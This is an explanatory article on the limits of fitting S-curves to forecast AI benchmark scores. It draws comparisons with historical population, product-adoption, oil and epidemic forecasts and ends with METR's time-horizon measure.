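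Even a good audit doesn't give a firm ceiling, because models sometimes pass broken tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the program's release notes. If all 31 are among the 82 flawed tasks, the ceiling rises from 84 to about 90 percent, which changes "never" to 33 months in the table.

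On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, such a count gives a ceiling well below the best score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, which suggests a ceiling near 70 percent. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Models can score above the estimated ceiling partly because some faults help them. When the hidden tests check too little, an incomplete repair passes. The engineers who reviewed the tasks found 34.1 percent broken, and for 9.4 percent of the tasks, the fault they named most often was weak tests. Counting only the other broken tasks still implies a ceiling of about 75 percent, so models must have been passing some of those too.

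Correcting the test is the better remedy, and it can make 100 percent a reasonable ceiling. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the page for a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrections and 12 removals the following month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 97.6 percent of the corrected version of the hardest tier. But a forecaster then has to rerun older models on the corrected test, or the change in the questions will look like a jump in ability.

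### A floor above zero

On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing still scores above zero. With four options per question, random guessing gives 25 percent on average. The curve then needs a floor, c:

f(t) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Leaving out the floor can cause a larger forecast error than setting the wrong ceiling. Suppose the models in the example know the answers to 5, 10 and 19 percent of the questions on a four-option test and guess the rest. Their scores are 28.75, 32.5 and 39.25 percent, and a model that knows 80 percent of the answers would score 85. With the floor set at 25 percent, the forecast date for that score is still 23 months after the third model. A straight line through the plain logits gives 56 months, yet it passes within one percentage point of all three scores, so the forecaster couldn't detect the error from the fit.

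Guessing also makes early progress hard to detect. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has 198 four-option questions. At a score of 28.75 percent, the standard error is 3.2 points, almost as large as the model's 3.75-point lead over chance.

Setting the floor at exactly 25 percent is not safe either. A model that can rule out one wrong option does better than chance without knowing the answer, and one that declines to answer does worse. Skilled people without expertise in the subject score 34 percent on GPQA even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

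Tests with few multiple-choice questions have a lower floor, but early scores on them are low too. In Humanity's Last Exam, 24 percent of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options, so random guessing adds at most about 5 points. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) treat the true floor as an open question and consider small rises near zero weak evidence of progress. If the example's scores of 5, 10 and 19 percent came from a test with a floor of 3 percent, the 80 percent date would be 16 months after the third model instead of 23.

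A forecaster who doesn't know the floor can estimate it along with the growth rate and the midpoint. The fit then has three parameters again, and the standard error of the 80 percent date rises from about three months to about ten.

### Ceilings fitted to real scores

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line and two four-parameter S-curves, a logistic and a Gompertz, to the frontier series of five tests, using scores from 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Four-parameter S-curves normally have a free floor as well as a free ceiling. Krakauer chose among the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a curve fits and adds a penalty for each parameter. A lower AIC is better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of less than 2 as too small to matter.

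| Test | Points in series | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, straight line | Ceiling of chosen curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none (line) |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none (line) |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
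| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

The logistic and Gompertz curves are never more than 1.3 apart, so the scores do not show which is right on any of the five tests. This is true even though, by late 2025, the leading models were near the top of the scale on most of these tests, well past the point where the two shapes should begin to separate. Either curve can fit the scores because it has four parameters and each test has only 7 to 10 data points.

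For MMLU, the scores barely distinguish an S-curve from a straight line, which has no ceiling. The standard small-sample correction to AIC penalises extra parameters much more heavily, and would rank the straight line first for both MMLU and HumanEval on Krakauer's figures. Krakauer used the fits to describe past growth, not to forecast, and warns that statistical conclusions from so small a sample are provisional.

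The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is 104 percent, a score no model can reach. Krakauer reads it as a sign that the test had not yet saturated. Capping L at 100 percent would remove the impossible value, but it would not help with the fitted ceiling of 92 percent for GPQA Diamond, which looks plausible.

Models have scored above the fitted ceiling. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported 92.4 percent in December 2025, four months before Krakauer's paper appeared, but that is only 0.4 points above the ceiling, which is less than one question. Later scores are clearly above it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 95.45 percent in the runs behind Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*. OpenAI reports 96.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis independently measured 96.3 percent, about eight questions above the ceiling. The fitted curve never reaches 95 percent, so it could not have been used to predict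 when models would.

The website LabIndex reports that Epoch AI thought about 8 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions might be invalid, which would have seemed to confirm a ceiling of 92 percent. But a model that guesses among four options would still match the answer key on about a quarter of the invalid questions, which would raise the ceiling to about 94 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored above that too, so either fewer questions are invalid or the model matches faulty keys more often than chance would. Epoch AI said more firmly that at least 90 percent of the test is valid, which is consistent with a score of 96 percent.

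## How have S-curve forecasts of populations, products and technologies turned out?

Forecasters fitted S-curves to populations and product sales long before anyone fitted one to AI test scores, and many of those early forecasts can now be checked. The most famous one stayed within 4 percent of the actual US population for forty years but was far off after that.

### The population of the United States

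In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints their reasoning. They supposed that a population in a limited area grows at a rate proportional to its present size and to the support the area can still provide. This is the logistic curve's differential equation in words. They expected the curve to give a rough idea of the population in the distant future if no "cataclysmic alteration of circumstances" intervened.

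Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give the curve as

y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 · exp(−0.03133x))

where y is the population in millions and x the number of years since 1780. The ceiling is 197.27 million. The curve reaches half of that when x = ln(67.32) / 0.03133 = 134.4, which is in 1914. The 1910 census counted 91.97 million people, or 47 percent of the ceiling, so all the data came from before the fitted midpoint, though only just.

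The curve passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910. These years are equally spaced, so the formula for three scores applies, and it gives the same ceiling. A census is much more accurate than a pass rate. A 1 percent change in the 1910 count would have moved the ceiling by only about 6 million people.

The table compares the curve with later censuses. The counts from 1950 onwards come from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*.

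| Census | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 (millions) | Count (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 |

The population passed the supposed ceiling in the 1960s and was 43 percent above it by 2000. Refitting the curve to more data had not helped. When the 1940 count was below the curve, Pearl and colleagues refitted it to all sixteen censuses and got a lower ceiling, 184 million. They declined to say which of their two curves would better predict the 1950 count. The new one was 5 percent too low in 1950 and 15 percent too low in 1960. A logistic curve that Texas A&M University fitted to the censuses up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million.

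Applying the three-score formula to each census in turn, together with the counts from 30 and 60 years earlier, shows what a forecaster would have concluded at the time:

| Latest census | Ceiling (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1850 | 431 |
| 1860 | none |
| 1870 | 313 |
| 1880 | 179 |
| 1890 | 134 |
| 1900 | 202 |
| 1910 | 198 |
| 1920 | 196 |
| 1930 | 204 |
| 1940 | 173 |
| 1950 | 231 |
| 1960 | 347 |
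| 1970 | none |

The early estimates vary widely, as the theory predicts. The four from 1900 to 1930 agree to within 5 percent, and a forecaster in 1930 could reasonably have thought the ceiling was settled, but part of that agreement was luck. Texas A&M's list gives the 1870 population as 39.8 million, about 3 percent more than the count Pearl and Reed used. With that figure, the 1900 estimate of the ceiling falls from 202 to 153 million, the 1930 estimate rises to 221 million, and the 1870 estimate rises from 313 million to about 1.3 billion.

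But small errors in the counts can't explain the later failure. Births surged after the Second World War, and immigration increased after 1965. Pearl and Reed could have replied that their condition no longer held, since circumstances had changed. However, nobody can check such a condition when making the forecast. In 1940, Pearl and colleagues did not know whether the low count was a passing fluctuation or the start of a new trend, and the population then rose above their curve.

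Belgium and France both outgrew the population limits estimated by Pierre-François Verhulst, the Belgian mathematician who invented the logistic curve. *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) reports that he fitted a curve to Belgium's population in 1815, 1830 and 1845 and got a ceiling of 6.6 million. Two years later, he changed the term that slows growth and got 9.5 million. Another author used newer figures and got 13.7 million. When Cramer wrote, Belgium had 10.2 million people and France had 58.7 million, well above Verhulst's limit of 40 million for France.

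World population also passed each of the successive limits that Pearl and others predicted, as *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve without a limit, which also failed. On that curve, growth keeps accelerating until the population becomes infinite in November 2026, but the actual growth rate peaked in the 1960s and the population is now a little over 8 billion.

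### Feller's objection

By 1940, Pearl and his collaborators had fitted logistic curves to the growth of fruit flies, cantaloupes and many human populations, and the good fits seemed to support a general law of growth. *An Investigation of the Logistic Model of Population Growth* (Winley, 2011) describes how the mathematician William Feller tested that inference. Feller took S-shaped data from an experiment, picked several other S-shaped functions at random, and found that the logistic curve fitted the data worst. He concluded that the logistic model's fit to observed growth added no significant evidence for the model beyond the plausibility of its underlying reasoning.

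Feller returned to the subject in the second volume of his probability textbook, first published in 1966 according to MacTutor's *William Feller's Probability Theory*. In a passage reproduced in *William Feller* (2020), a page of quotations, he notes that people had found logistic growth in both the height and the weight of plants and animals, although the two cannot both be logistic. For example, if height follows a logistic curve and weight increases as the cube of height, then weight follows an S-curve that is steepest at 42 percent of its ceiling, rather than at 50 percent as a logistic curve would be.

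Pearl and Reed's data show how much the choice of curve can change a forecast. A Gompertz curve can pass through the same three censuses as their logistic curve, and it stays within 5 percent of all the others up to 1910. The logistic curve stays within about 3 percent. But the Gompertz curve has a ceiling of nearly 11 billion people, 55 times the logistic curve's. For 2000, the logistic curve gives 185 million and the Gompertz curve gives 416 million. The census counted 281 million.

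Ecologists also dispute whether the reasoning behind the logistic equation is plausible. Uchmański (2026) argues in *Why I don't like logistic equation?* that they adopted it more for its simplicity than for its realism. He instead simulates individual insects competing for food and counts them from time to time. Some simulated populations level off as a logistic curve would, but others oscillate or die out, depending for example on how the food supply changes.

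### New products and the Bass model

Marketing researchers have studied early S-curve fits more systematically, because companies want to know how many people will eventually buy a new product. Their standard tool is the Bass model, in which the number of new buyers per year is

(p + q · N/m) · (m − N)

Here N is the number of people who have already bought the product, and the ceiling, m, is the number who ever will. The last factor, m − N, is the number who have yet to buy. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly rate at which they buy without influence from others, and the coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much more likely they become to buy as the product spreads. If p is zero, the model reduces to the logistic curve, with q as the growth rate.

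*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, an online marketing text, puts the average q between 0.38 and 0.53. A product with m = 1 million, p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 would start by selling at a rate of 10,000 a year, all to people who buy independently of others. Once a quarter of the market has bought it, the rate is 82,500 a year, mostly through imitation. The rate reaches 105,000 at the halfway point and falls to 77,500 at three quarters, because fewer potential buyers remain.

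Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, examined what happens when a forecaster estimates m, p and q together and then repeats the fit as sales come in. They used nonlinear least squares, which chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. Across twelve innovations, a 10 percent rise in the observed number of buyers went with these average changes:

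| Parameter | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Market size, m | up about 5% |
| Coefficient of imitation, q | down about 10% |
| Coefficient of innovation, p | up about 15% |

The estimated ceiling therefore rises with the data, about half as fast. If it kept rising at this rate until it reached the true market size, the estimate made when half of the eventual buyers had bought would have been about 30 percent too low. The fall in q reflects the familiar trade-off in which a lower growth rate goes with a higher ceiling.

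Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated sales from the Bass model itself, so that the drift could not come from a market enlarged by population growth, falling prices or advertising. The market size never changed and the model was exactly right, but the estimates drifted by about the same amounts. Under conditions typical of marketing data, the fits could underestimate m and p by 20 percent and overestimate q by 30 percent. The bias, which they traced to ill-conditioning, was worse with noisier data, fewer data points and a larger gap between the latest sales and the true ceiling.

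The simulations show that a rising series of estimated ceilings is no evidence that a market is growing, though they don't prove that real markets stay the same size. The researchers also tried more flexible models with extra parameters for six innovations, and the drift got worse.

### Why the ceiling lands just above the latest figure

Van den Bulte and Lilien noted that published estimates of the ceiling were often close to the number of buyers in the last period observed. For example, changing the third of the invented test scores from earlier from 19 percent to 15 gives a fitted ceiling of 20 percent, only 5 points above the latest score.

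The reason is that the logistic curve is symmetric. Scores of 5, 10 and 15 rise by equal amounts, which can happen on this curve only if the middle score is at the midpoint. The ceiling must then be twice the middle score. A slightly low third score is therefore enough to make the fitted curve imply that growth has already peaked. On a 40-task test, the difference between 19 and 15 percent is less than two tasks.

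An error in the other direction can leave the fit with no ceiling. A forecaster is likely to reject a fit with no ceiling, or with one far above 100 percent, but a ceiling of 40 percent looks plausible. Suppose the true third score is 19 percent and is measured with a standard error of one percentage point. About 16 percent of the time, the measured score exceeds 20 percent and the fit has no ceiling. If the forecaster discards those cases, the median of the remaining ceiling estimates is 83 percent instead of the correct 100.

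Discarding bad fits only partly explains the drift, whose size and even direction depend on the true curve. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2002) fitted the Bass model to simulated sales with more varied shapes and to twelve real products. When the data were skewed to the left, the estimated ceiling rose and q fell as data arrived, as in the earlier study. When the data were more skewed to the right than the Bass model allows, with a longer tail of late buyers, the estimated ceiling started too high and then fell, while q rose.

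A forecaster who knew which way the true curve was skewed could correct for this, but most of the evidence about skew comes from late buyers. Bemmaor and Lee tried a more flexible model that can represent skew in either direction. On real products, it beat the Bass model at forecasting one period ahead, but its accuracy declined faster at two and three periods ahead, and its estimates drifted more.

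### Modis's account of fitting S-curves

Theodore Modis, whose simulations with Alain Debecker measured the error of fitted ceilings, also fitted S-curves to real data for a living, and by 2007 had made between 15,000 and 20,000 fits in 22 years. Modis reported that every fitting program tends to put the ceiling too low. The curve flattens "as early and as low as it is allowed", and errors in the data allow it to flatten even earlier and lower. To correct for this, Modis fitted the same data several times with different weights on the points and kept the fit with the highest ceiling, usually the one that gave the most weight to recent data. In *Strengths and weaknesses of the logistic function used in forecasting* (2022), Modis still lists the low ceiling among the method's practical problems.

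The remedy moves the estimate in the right direction, but forecasters have no way to calculate how far to move it. Modis used it to forecast the number of American Nobel laureates, and ten years later his forecast was still 18 percent too low. Two other researchers published the miss. Modis replied that it was bad luck and that 18 percent was within the error expected at 95 percent confidence. This defence is fair if readers see the error range along with the curve. But it also means that a forecaster with two decades of experience, who knew about the bias and corrected for it, could not promise to come within 18 percent.

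Modis maintains that S-curves forecast well when people use them with good judgment. The forecaster needs a reason to expect logistic growth, such as competition for a limited resource, and must decide what is growing. Fitting Microsoft's quarterly revenue gives a very different forecast from fitting its cumulative revenue. Modis preferred the cumulative version and thought it might be about halfway to its ceiling, which would put quarterly revenue near its peak. Microsoft's annual revenue has instead risen from about $51 billion in 2007 to about $282 billion in 2025, more than tripling after inflation.

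Modis had made an exception in case Microsoft underwent a major change, and cloud computing arguably was one. The exception serves the same purpose as Pearl and Reed's condition. Modis considers an event normal if its kind occurred during the period the data cover, including powerful new products from competitors, so only an unprecedented event invalidates a forecast. This is more precise than "no cataclysm", but people can still disagree afterwards about whether an event was unprecedented.

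### Hubbert's outside estimate

All of these forecasters tried to infer the ceiling from the growth they were fitting. M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, instead took the ceiling from an outside estimate in his 1956 forecast of US oil production. Cumulative production follows an S-curve whose ceiling is the total oil the country will ever extract. Geologists could estimate that total from the rocks and past discoveries, and Hubbert used two estimates, 150 and 200 billion barrels.

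Annual production is the slope of the cumulative curve, so on a symmetric curve it peaks when half of the oil has been produced. The United States had already produced a little over 50 billion barrels and was producing about 2.6 billion more each year. Assuming a total of 150 billion barrels, the halfway point of 75 billion was less than a decade away, and Hubbert put the peak at about 1965. Assuming a total of 200 billion, he put it at about 1970. Raising the ceiling by a third delayed the peak by only five years, because the outside estimate of the total had removed most of the uncertainty in a fit that also had to estimate the ceiling.

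US production did peak in 1970, as forecast using the higher of the two totals. The lower total would have missed by five years, and the production figures available in 1956 gave no way to tell which total was better. Both totals also depended on assumptions about which oil would be profitable to extract. Production fell for most of the next four decades, until horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made more shale deposits profitable. Annual production passed its 1970 record in 2018, and the total extracted is now well above 200 billion barrels.

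## Why could epidemic forecasters not date the peak in advance?

The peak of an epidemic, like Hubbert's oil peak, is the midpoint of a cumulative curve. Epidemiologists usually start from the SIR model, which divides people into the susceptible, the infected and the removed, who have recovered or died. Infected people pass the disease to susceptible ones, so the number of new cases per day is proportional to the product of the two groups' sizes. If nobody recovered, the cumulative count would therefore follow the logistic equation exactly, with the population as its ceiling. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem point out in *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks* that the count is still roughly logistic in many models with recovery.

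New cases per day peak at the curve's midpoint, t0, so predicting the date of the peak means estimating t0 from the lower half of the S-curve. Prasse and colleagues added tiny random errors to a logistic curve and refitted it 10,000 times. They found that the fitting problem was ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data can cause large errors in the estimates. A good fit up to the day of the forecast did not make the later predictions accurate.

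### Spain in March 2020

*Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) concludes that no one can forecast the peak or end of an epidemic while it is still growing.

They extended the SIR model with a group of susceptible people in confinement, who cannot catch the disease. People enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a daily rate p, because they have essential jobs, for example, or stop complying. As long as only a small part of the population has caught the disease, the number of active infections grows at the rate

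β · S/N − γ

where β is the transmission rate, S/N the share of people still exposed, and γ the daily rate at which infected people recover or die. During a lockdown, S/N falls from 1 towards p / (p + q). If that is low enough to make the growth rate negative, infections peak. Otherwise they settle into slower exponential growth, which continues until the disease begins to run out of susceptible people. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend is no proof that a peak is coming.

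Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spain's official daily counts for 1 to 29 March 2020, taking the closure of schools on 11 March as the start of confinement. They used a Bayesian method, which assigns a probability to every combination of parameters instead of picking the best one. The model matched the past well, but its 95 percent range for the future included both a curve that flattened and one that kept growing exponentially. The fit gave a 26 percent probability that the lockdown would produce a peak and a 74 percent probability that it would only slow the growth.

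Up to 29 March, an epidemic that would peak looked almost the same in the data as one that would keep growing. The median estimates were β = 0.425, γ = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007 per day. With these values, 10 percent of people stay exposed in the long run, but infections peak only if that share falls below γ/β, or 4.9 percent. Infections therefore keep growing, though their doubling time eventually lengthens from 1.7 days before the lockdown to 31 days. Changing q to 0.060 and p to 0.002 moves the curve by at most 1.3 percent up to 29 March, but the new curve peaks around 15 May, when the original curve is 2.4 times as high and still rising.

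Setting the growth rate to zero gives the date of the peak. The table varies only p and keeps the other medians.

| Confined people who leave confinement each day | Peak in active infections, days after 11 March |
|---|---|
| 0% | 49 |
| 0.1% | 54 |
| 0.2% | 62 |
| 0.3% | 87 |
| 0.4% | no peak |

The researchers' own distribution of peak dates was broad too, even after they left out the 74 percent of cases that had no peak. Spain's active infections actually peaked around 18 April, after 38 days, earlier than in any row of the table. The government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the last data point, and Castro and colleagues think this may have played an important role. Even with data from three weeks after the peak, their estimates of when the epidemic would end spanned about three months.

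To test whether bad data were to blame, they generated error-free data from their own equations, using the median parameters, and fitted the growing phase again. Those parameters produce no peak, but the fit still gave a 3 percent chance of one and a wide range of possible futures. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range, for either the real or the artificial series. Perfect data should in principle determine the parameters, as they do for a logistic curve, so the remaining spread presumably comes from the fit's allowance for errors, which these data lacked but real case counts always contain.

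### A bell curve for American deaths

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published a much more definite forecast on 26 March 2020, and it soon came up at White House press conferences. Findl and Suárez (2021), in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, explain the method. IHME assumed that cumulative deaths in each place would follow

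D(t) = (L/2) · (1 + erf(α(t − t0)))

where erf is the Gaussian error function, L the final number of deaths and α the speed of the rise. This is a probit curve with a free ceiling, and its slope, the number of deaths per day, is a symmetric bell. Since American data covered only the start of the curve, IHME took the effect of social distancing from Wuhan, the one city where a whole epidemic had run its course. Its director, Christopher Murray, argued that models of disease transmission ignored how people respond to an epidemic, while the Wuhan data included that response.

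IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020) gives a central forecast of about 81,000 US deaths through August, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) gives the forecast peak as 15 April, with 2,271 deaths that day.

That date was about right for the first wave, as daily deaths peaked in mid-April at a little over 2,000. The early American counts probably contributed little to this accuracy, because so much of the timing came from Wuhan. The forecast decline was too fast. A single bell curve with that total and that peak falls to half its height in 17 days, but actual daily deaths took about six weeks to halve. They rose again in the summer and far exceeded the April peak the following winter. By the end of August 2020, the country had recorded more than 180,000 deaths, above the top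 of IHME's range.

Forecasts for single states were less stable. Between 27 and 30 March, IHME raised its projection for New York from 10,243 deaths to 15,546 (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020, *Caution Warranted*) but lowered the upper limit from 26,444 to 22,255. By 22 June, 31,125 people had died there.

Even IHME's next-day forecasts of deaths missed badly. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared them with actual deaths from 30 March to 2 April. Depending on the day, between 51 and 76 percent of states had deaths outside the 95 percent interval, when about 5 percent should have. Most of the misses were too high on 30 March and too low on 31 March, so irregular reporting may explain some of them, but an interval for reported deaths should have allowed for that. In April the intervals contained far more of the outcomes, but mainly because they had become wider,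 and the central forecasts did not improve.

Jewell and colleagues objected that the model had "no epidemiologic basis" and assumed that distancing would work equally well everywhere and stay in force. They thought it might be reliable only for short-term projections and advised policymakers to consult several models.

IHME changed its method twice within six weeks. On 17 April it replaced the single bell curve with a weighted sum of 13 bell curves whose peaks were two days apart, which allowed a slow decline after a fast rise. On 4 May it combined the curve fit with a model of disease transmission, and the projected death total nearly doubled, reaching 143,357 by 20 May. IHME explained that it had designed the first model to predict when hospitals would be busiest, and that the model had assumed states would keep strict distancing in place until the end of May, which they did not. The first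 point is fair, given how the mid-April date turned out, and the second is the same kind of condition that Pearl and Reed attached to their population curve.

### Farr's law and AIDS

Jewell and colleagues also compared IHME's bell curve to Farr's law, a nineteenth-century rule that epidemics rise and fall symmetrically. The rule had already failed publicly once, when Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir used it in 1990 to forecast the American AIDS epidemic from cases diagnosed up to 1987.

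The forecasters needed only the ratio of each year's cases to those of the year before. On a bell curve this ratio shrinks by a constant factor every year, which they put at 0.8647. There were 19,333 cases in 1987 and they projected 21,978 for 1988, a ratio of 1.137. Multiplying by 0.8647 gives a ratio of 0.983 and 21,604 cases for 1989, and multiplying again gives 0.850 and 18,363 cases for 1990. They projected that new cases would peak in late 1988 and fall to 921 in 1995, with about 200,000 cases in the whole epidemic.

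Small errors in the factor compound quickly. The 1995 projection applies the factor 36 times, once for 1988, twice for 1989 and so on up to eight times for 1995. With the same growth up to 1987, raising the factor from 0.8647 to 0.90 would have quadrupled the projection for 1995.

The count of AIDS cases passed the predicted total within two years. CDC's *The Second 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* reports 206,392 cases by the end of 1991. CDC's *First 500,000 AIDS Cases* reports 501,310 by October 1995, and CDC had counted 774,467 by the end of 2000. Oncology NEWS International's *CDC Reports Most Recent AIDS Figures* (1996) gives CDC's estimate of 62,600 new cases for 1995, which is 68 times the projection for that year. Health officials widened the definition of AIDS in late 1987 and again in 1993, which accounts for part of the excess, but the count had passed 200,000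 before the second change.

Critics spotted the problem as soon as the forecast appeared. According to Nishiura (2007), *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, they cited a late-1980s survey which implied that the number of people already infected with HIV was about five times the total number of AIDS cases forecast. AIDS usually develops years after infection, so most of these people could not yet appear in the annual case counts.

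### Recognising the peak afterwards

Forecasters usually learn the date of a peak only around the time it happens or later. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) tested this on the SIR model. By the time an outbreak peaked, the data had raised the probability assigned to the true peak date more than 20-fold on average. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that in the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, a fitted S-curve could reveal each of three turning points only 5 to 10 days after it occurred. One of the three was the start of a second wave, which a single S-curve cannot represent.

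The estimated peak date depends on the choice of curve, even in hindsight. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* (Zhao, Musa and colleagues, 2019) fitted three S-curves to Zika cases in Brazilian states: the Gompertz, the logistic, and the Richards, which is a logistic with an extra parameter for asymmetry. With data from the whole epidemic in Bahia, the Gompertz curve put the turning point at 20 February 2016, the logistic at 27 February and the Richards at 13 March. All three explained more than 98 percent of the variation in the counts. Each date had a 95 percent interval about a week wide, but the earliest and latest dates were 22 days apart.

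### Case counts and test scores

Epidemic forecasters were better equipped than anyone who fits curves to AI scores. They knew how infections spread, whereas nobody has an established equation for how a benchmark score rises. Castro and colleagues also had more data, with 29 daily counts from a single month, while each of Krakauer's frontier series had 7 to 10 points spread over years.

Forecasters also knew the size of the population, but this gave them only a loose upper limit on infections, because lockdowns could halt the disease long before it ran out of people to infect. Jewell and colleagues calculated that IHME's projection implied infections in less than 5 percent of the population. Test scores are easier to forecast in this respect, since 100 percent is a reasonable ceiling for a test with sound tasks.

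Fits to AI scores are poorly identified too, because the problem comes from the shape of the curve's lower half, whatever the curve measures. As in the Spanish case, a slowdown can also mislead the fit, because logistic and Gompertz curves always end in a plateau and cannot represent growth that slows and then continues at a lower rate. If gains on an AI test shrink while the score is still at 30 percent, a fit with a free ceiling will treat this as the approach to a plateau, although progress may only have slowed.

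Epidemics are hard to forecast partly because people change their behaviour in response to them, a problem that may not carry over to AI capability scores. The Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster* points out that bringing an umbrella doesn't affect a storm, but staying at home can change the course of an epidemic. A frightening forecast can even lead people to prevent the outcome it predicts. Researchers at Northeastern University found that several diseases became harder to predict as they added more data, partly because people had changed their behaviour in the meantime.

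Predicting that a model will soon solve a test's tasks does not make those tasks harder. AI developers do react to scores, for example by training models on the skills a test measures or by holding back a model that seems dangerous. These reactions could make a crossing date earlier or later, but they probably work more slowly than a lockdown, which can cut an epidemic's growth within weeks. Errors in epidemic forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how large the errors will be for AI scores. The simulated fits are better evidence because nobody in a simulation reacts to the forecast.

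### Shorter forecasts from many models

Epidemiologists responded by forecasting over shorter periods, stating probabilities and combining models. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes a shared collection of forecasts that the CDC and a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up in early April 2020. More than 90 teams submitted forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Many of these were quantiles, such as the number that a team thought deaths had a 97.5 percent chance of not exceeding. Each week the organisers combined the latest submissions into one ensemble forecast, which the CDC published.

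*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that an ensemble of models was more consistently accurate than the individual models. Errors still grew the further ahead the forecasts looked, and were three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. Combining models cancels some of the errors that differ between them, but it can't remove an error they all share, such as failing to foresee a new lockdown.

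## What happened when an S-curve was fitted to METR's time horizons?

On 9 February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's time horizons, perhaps the best-known measure of AI progress, were following an S-curve that had passed its midpoint eight months earlier. Their curve flattened at a little over three hours. Eleven days later, METR published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for a new model.

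### From pass rates to task lengths

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because a benchmark score is a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. They timed human experts on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated how long a task has to be before a model fails half the time. The UK AI Security Institute applies the same idea to hacking tasks.

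For each model, METR fits the curve

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

where p is the probability that the model completes a task, t the time the task takes a person, and σ the logistic function. METR estimates h and β from the model's successes and failures. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. It also gives the horizon for other success rates. For 80 percent, this is h · (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes.

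The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Unlike a pass rate, which can't exceed 100 percent, h can be any positive number of minutes. The logistic curve in METR's formula describes how success depends on task length and doesn't limit how h changes from one model to the next. If a second S-curve is fitted to the horizons of successive models over time, its ceiling therefore has no natural value and has to be estimated from the data, as in Pearl and Reed's fit to the US population.

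### The case for a midpoint in the past

METR found that the time horizons of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line explained 98 percent of the variation. If the trend continued, within five years models would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. In the same paper, METR briefly considered a sigmoid and reported that its midpoint would lie far in the future. METR now says on its website that it doesn't use one because growth shows no sign of slowing, and because small differences in data from the left side of the curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

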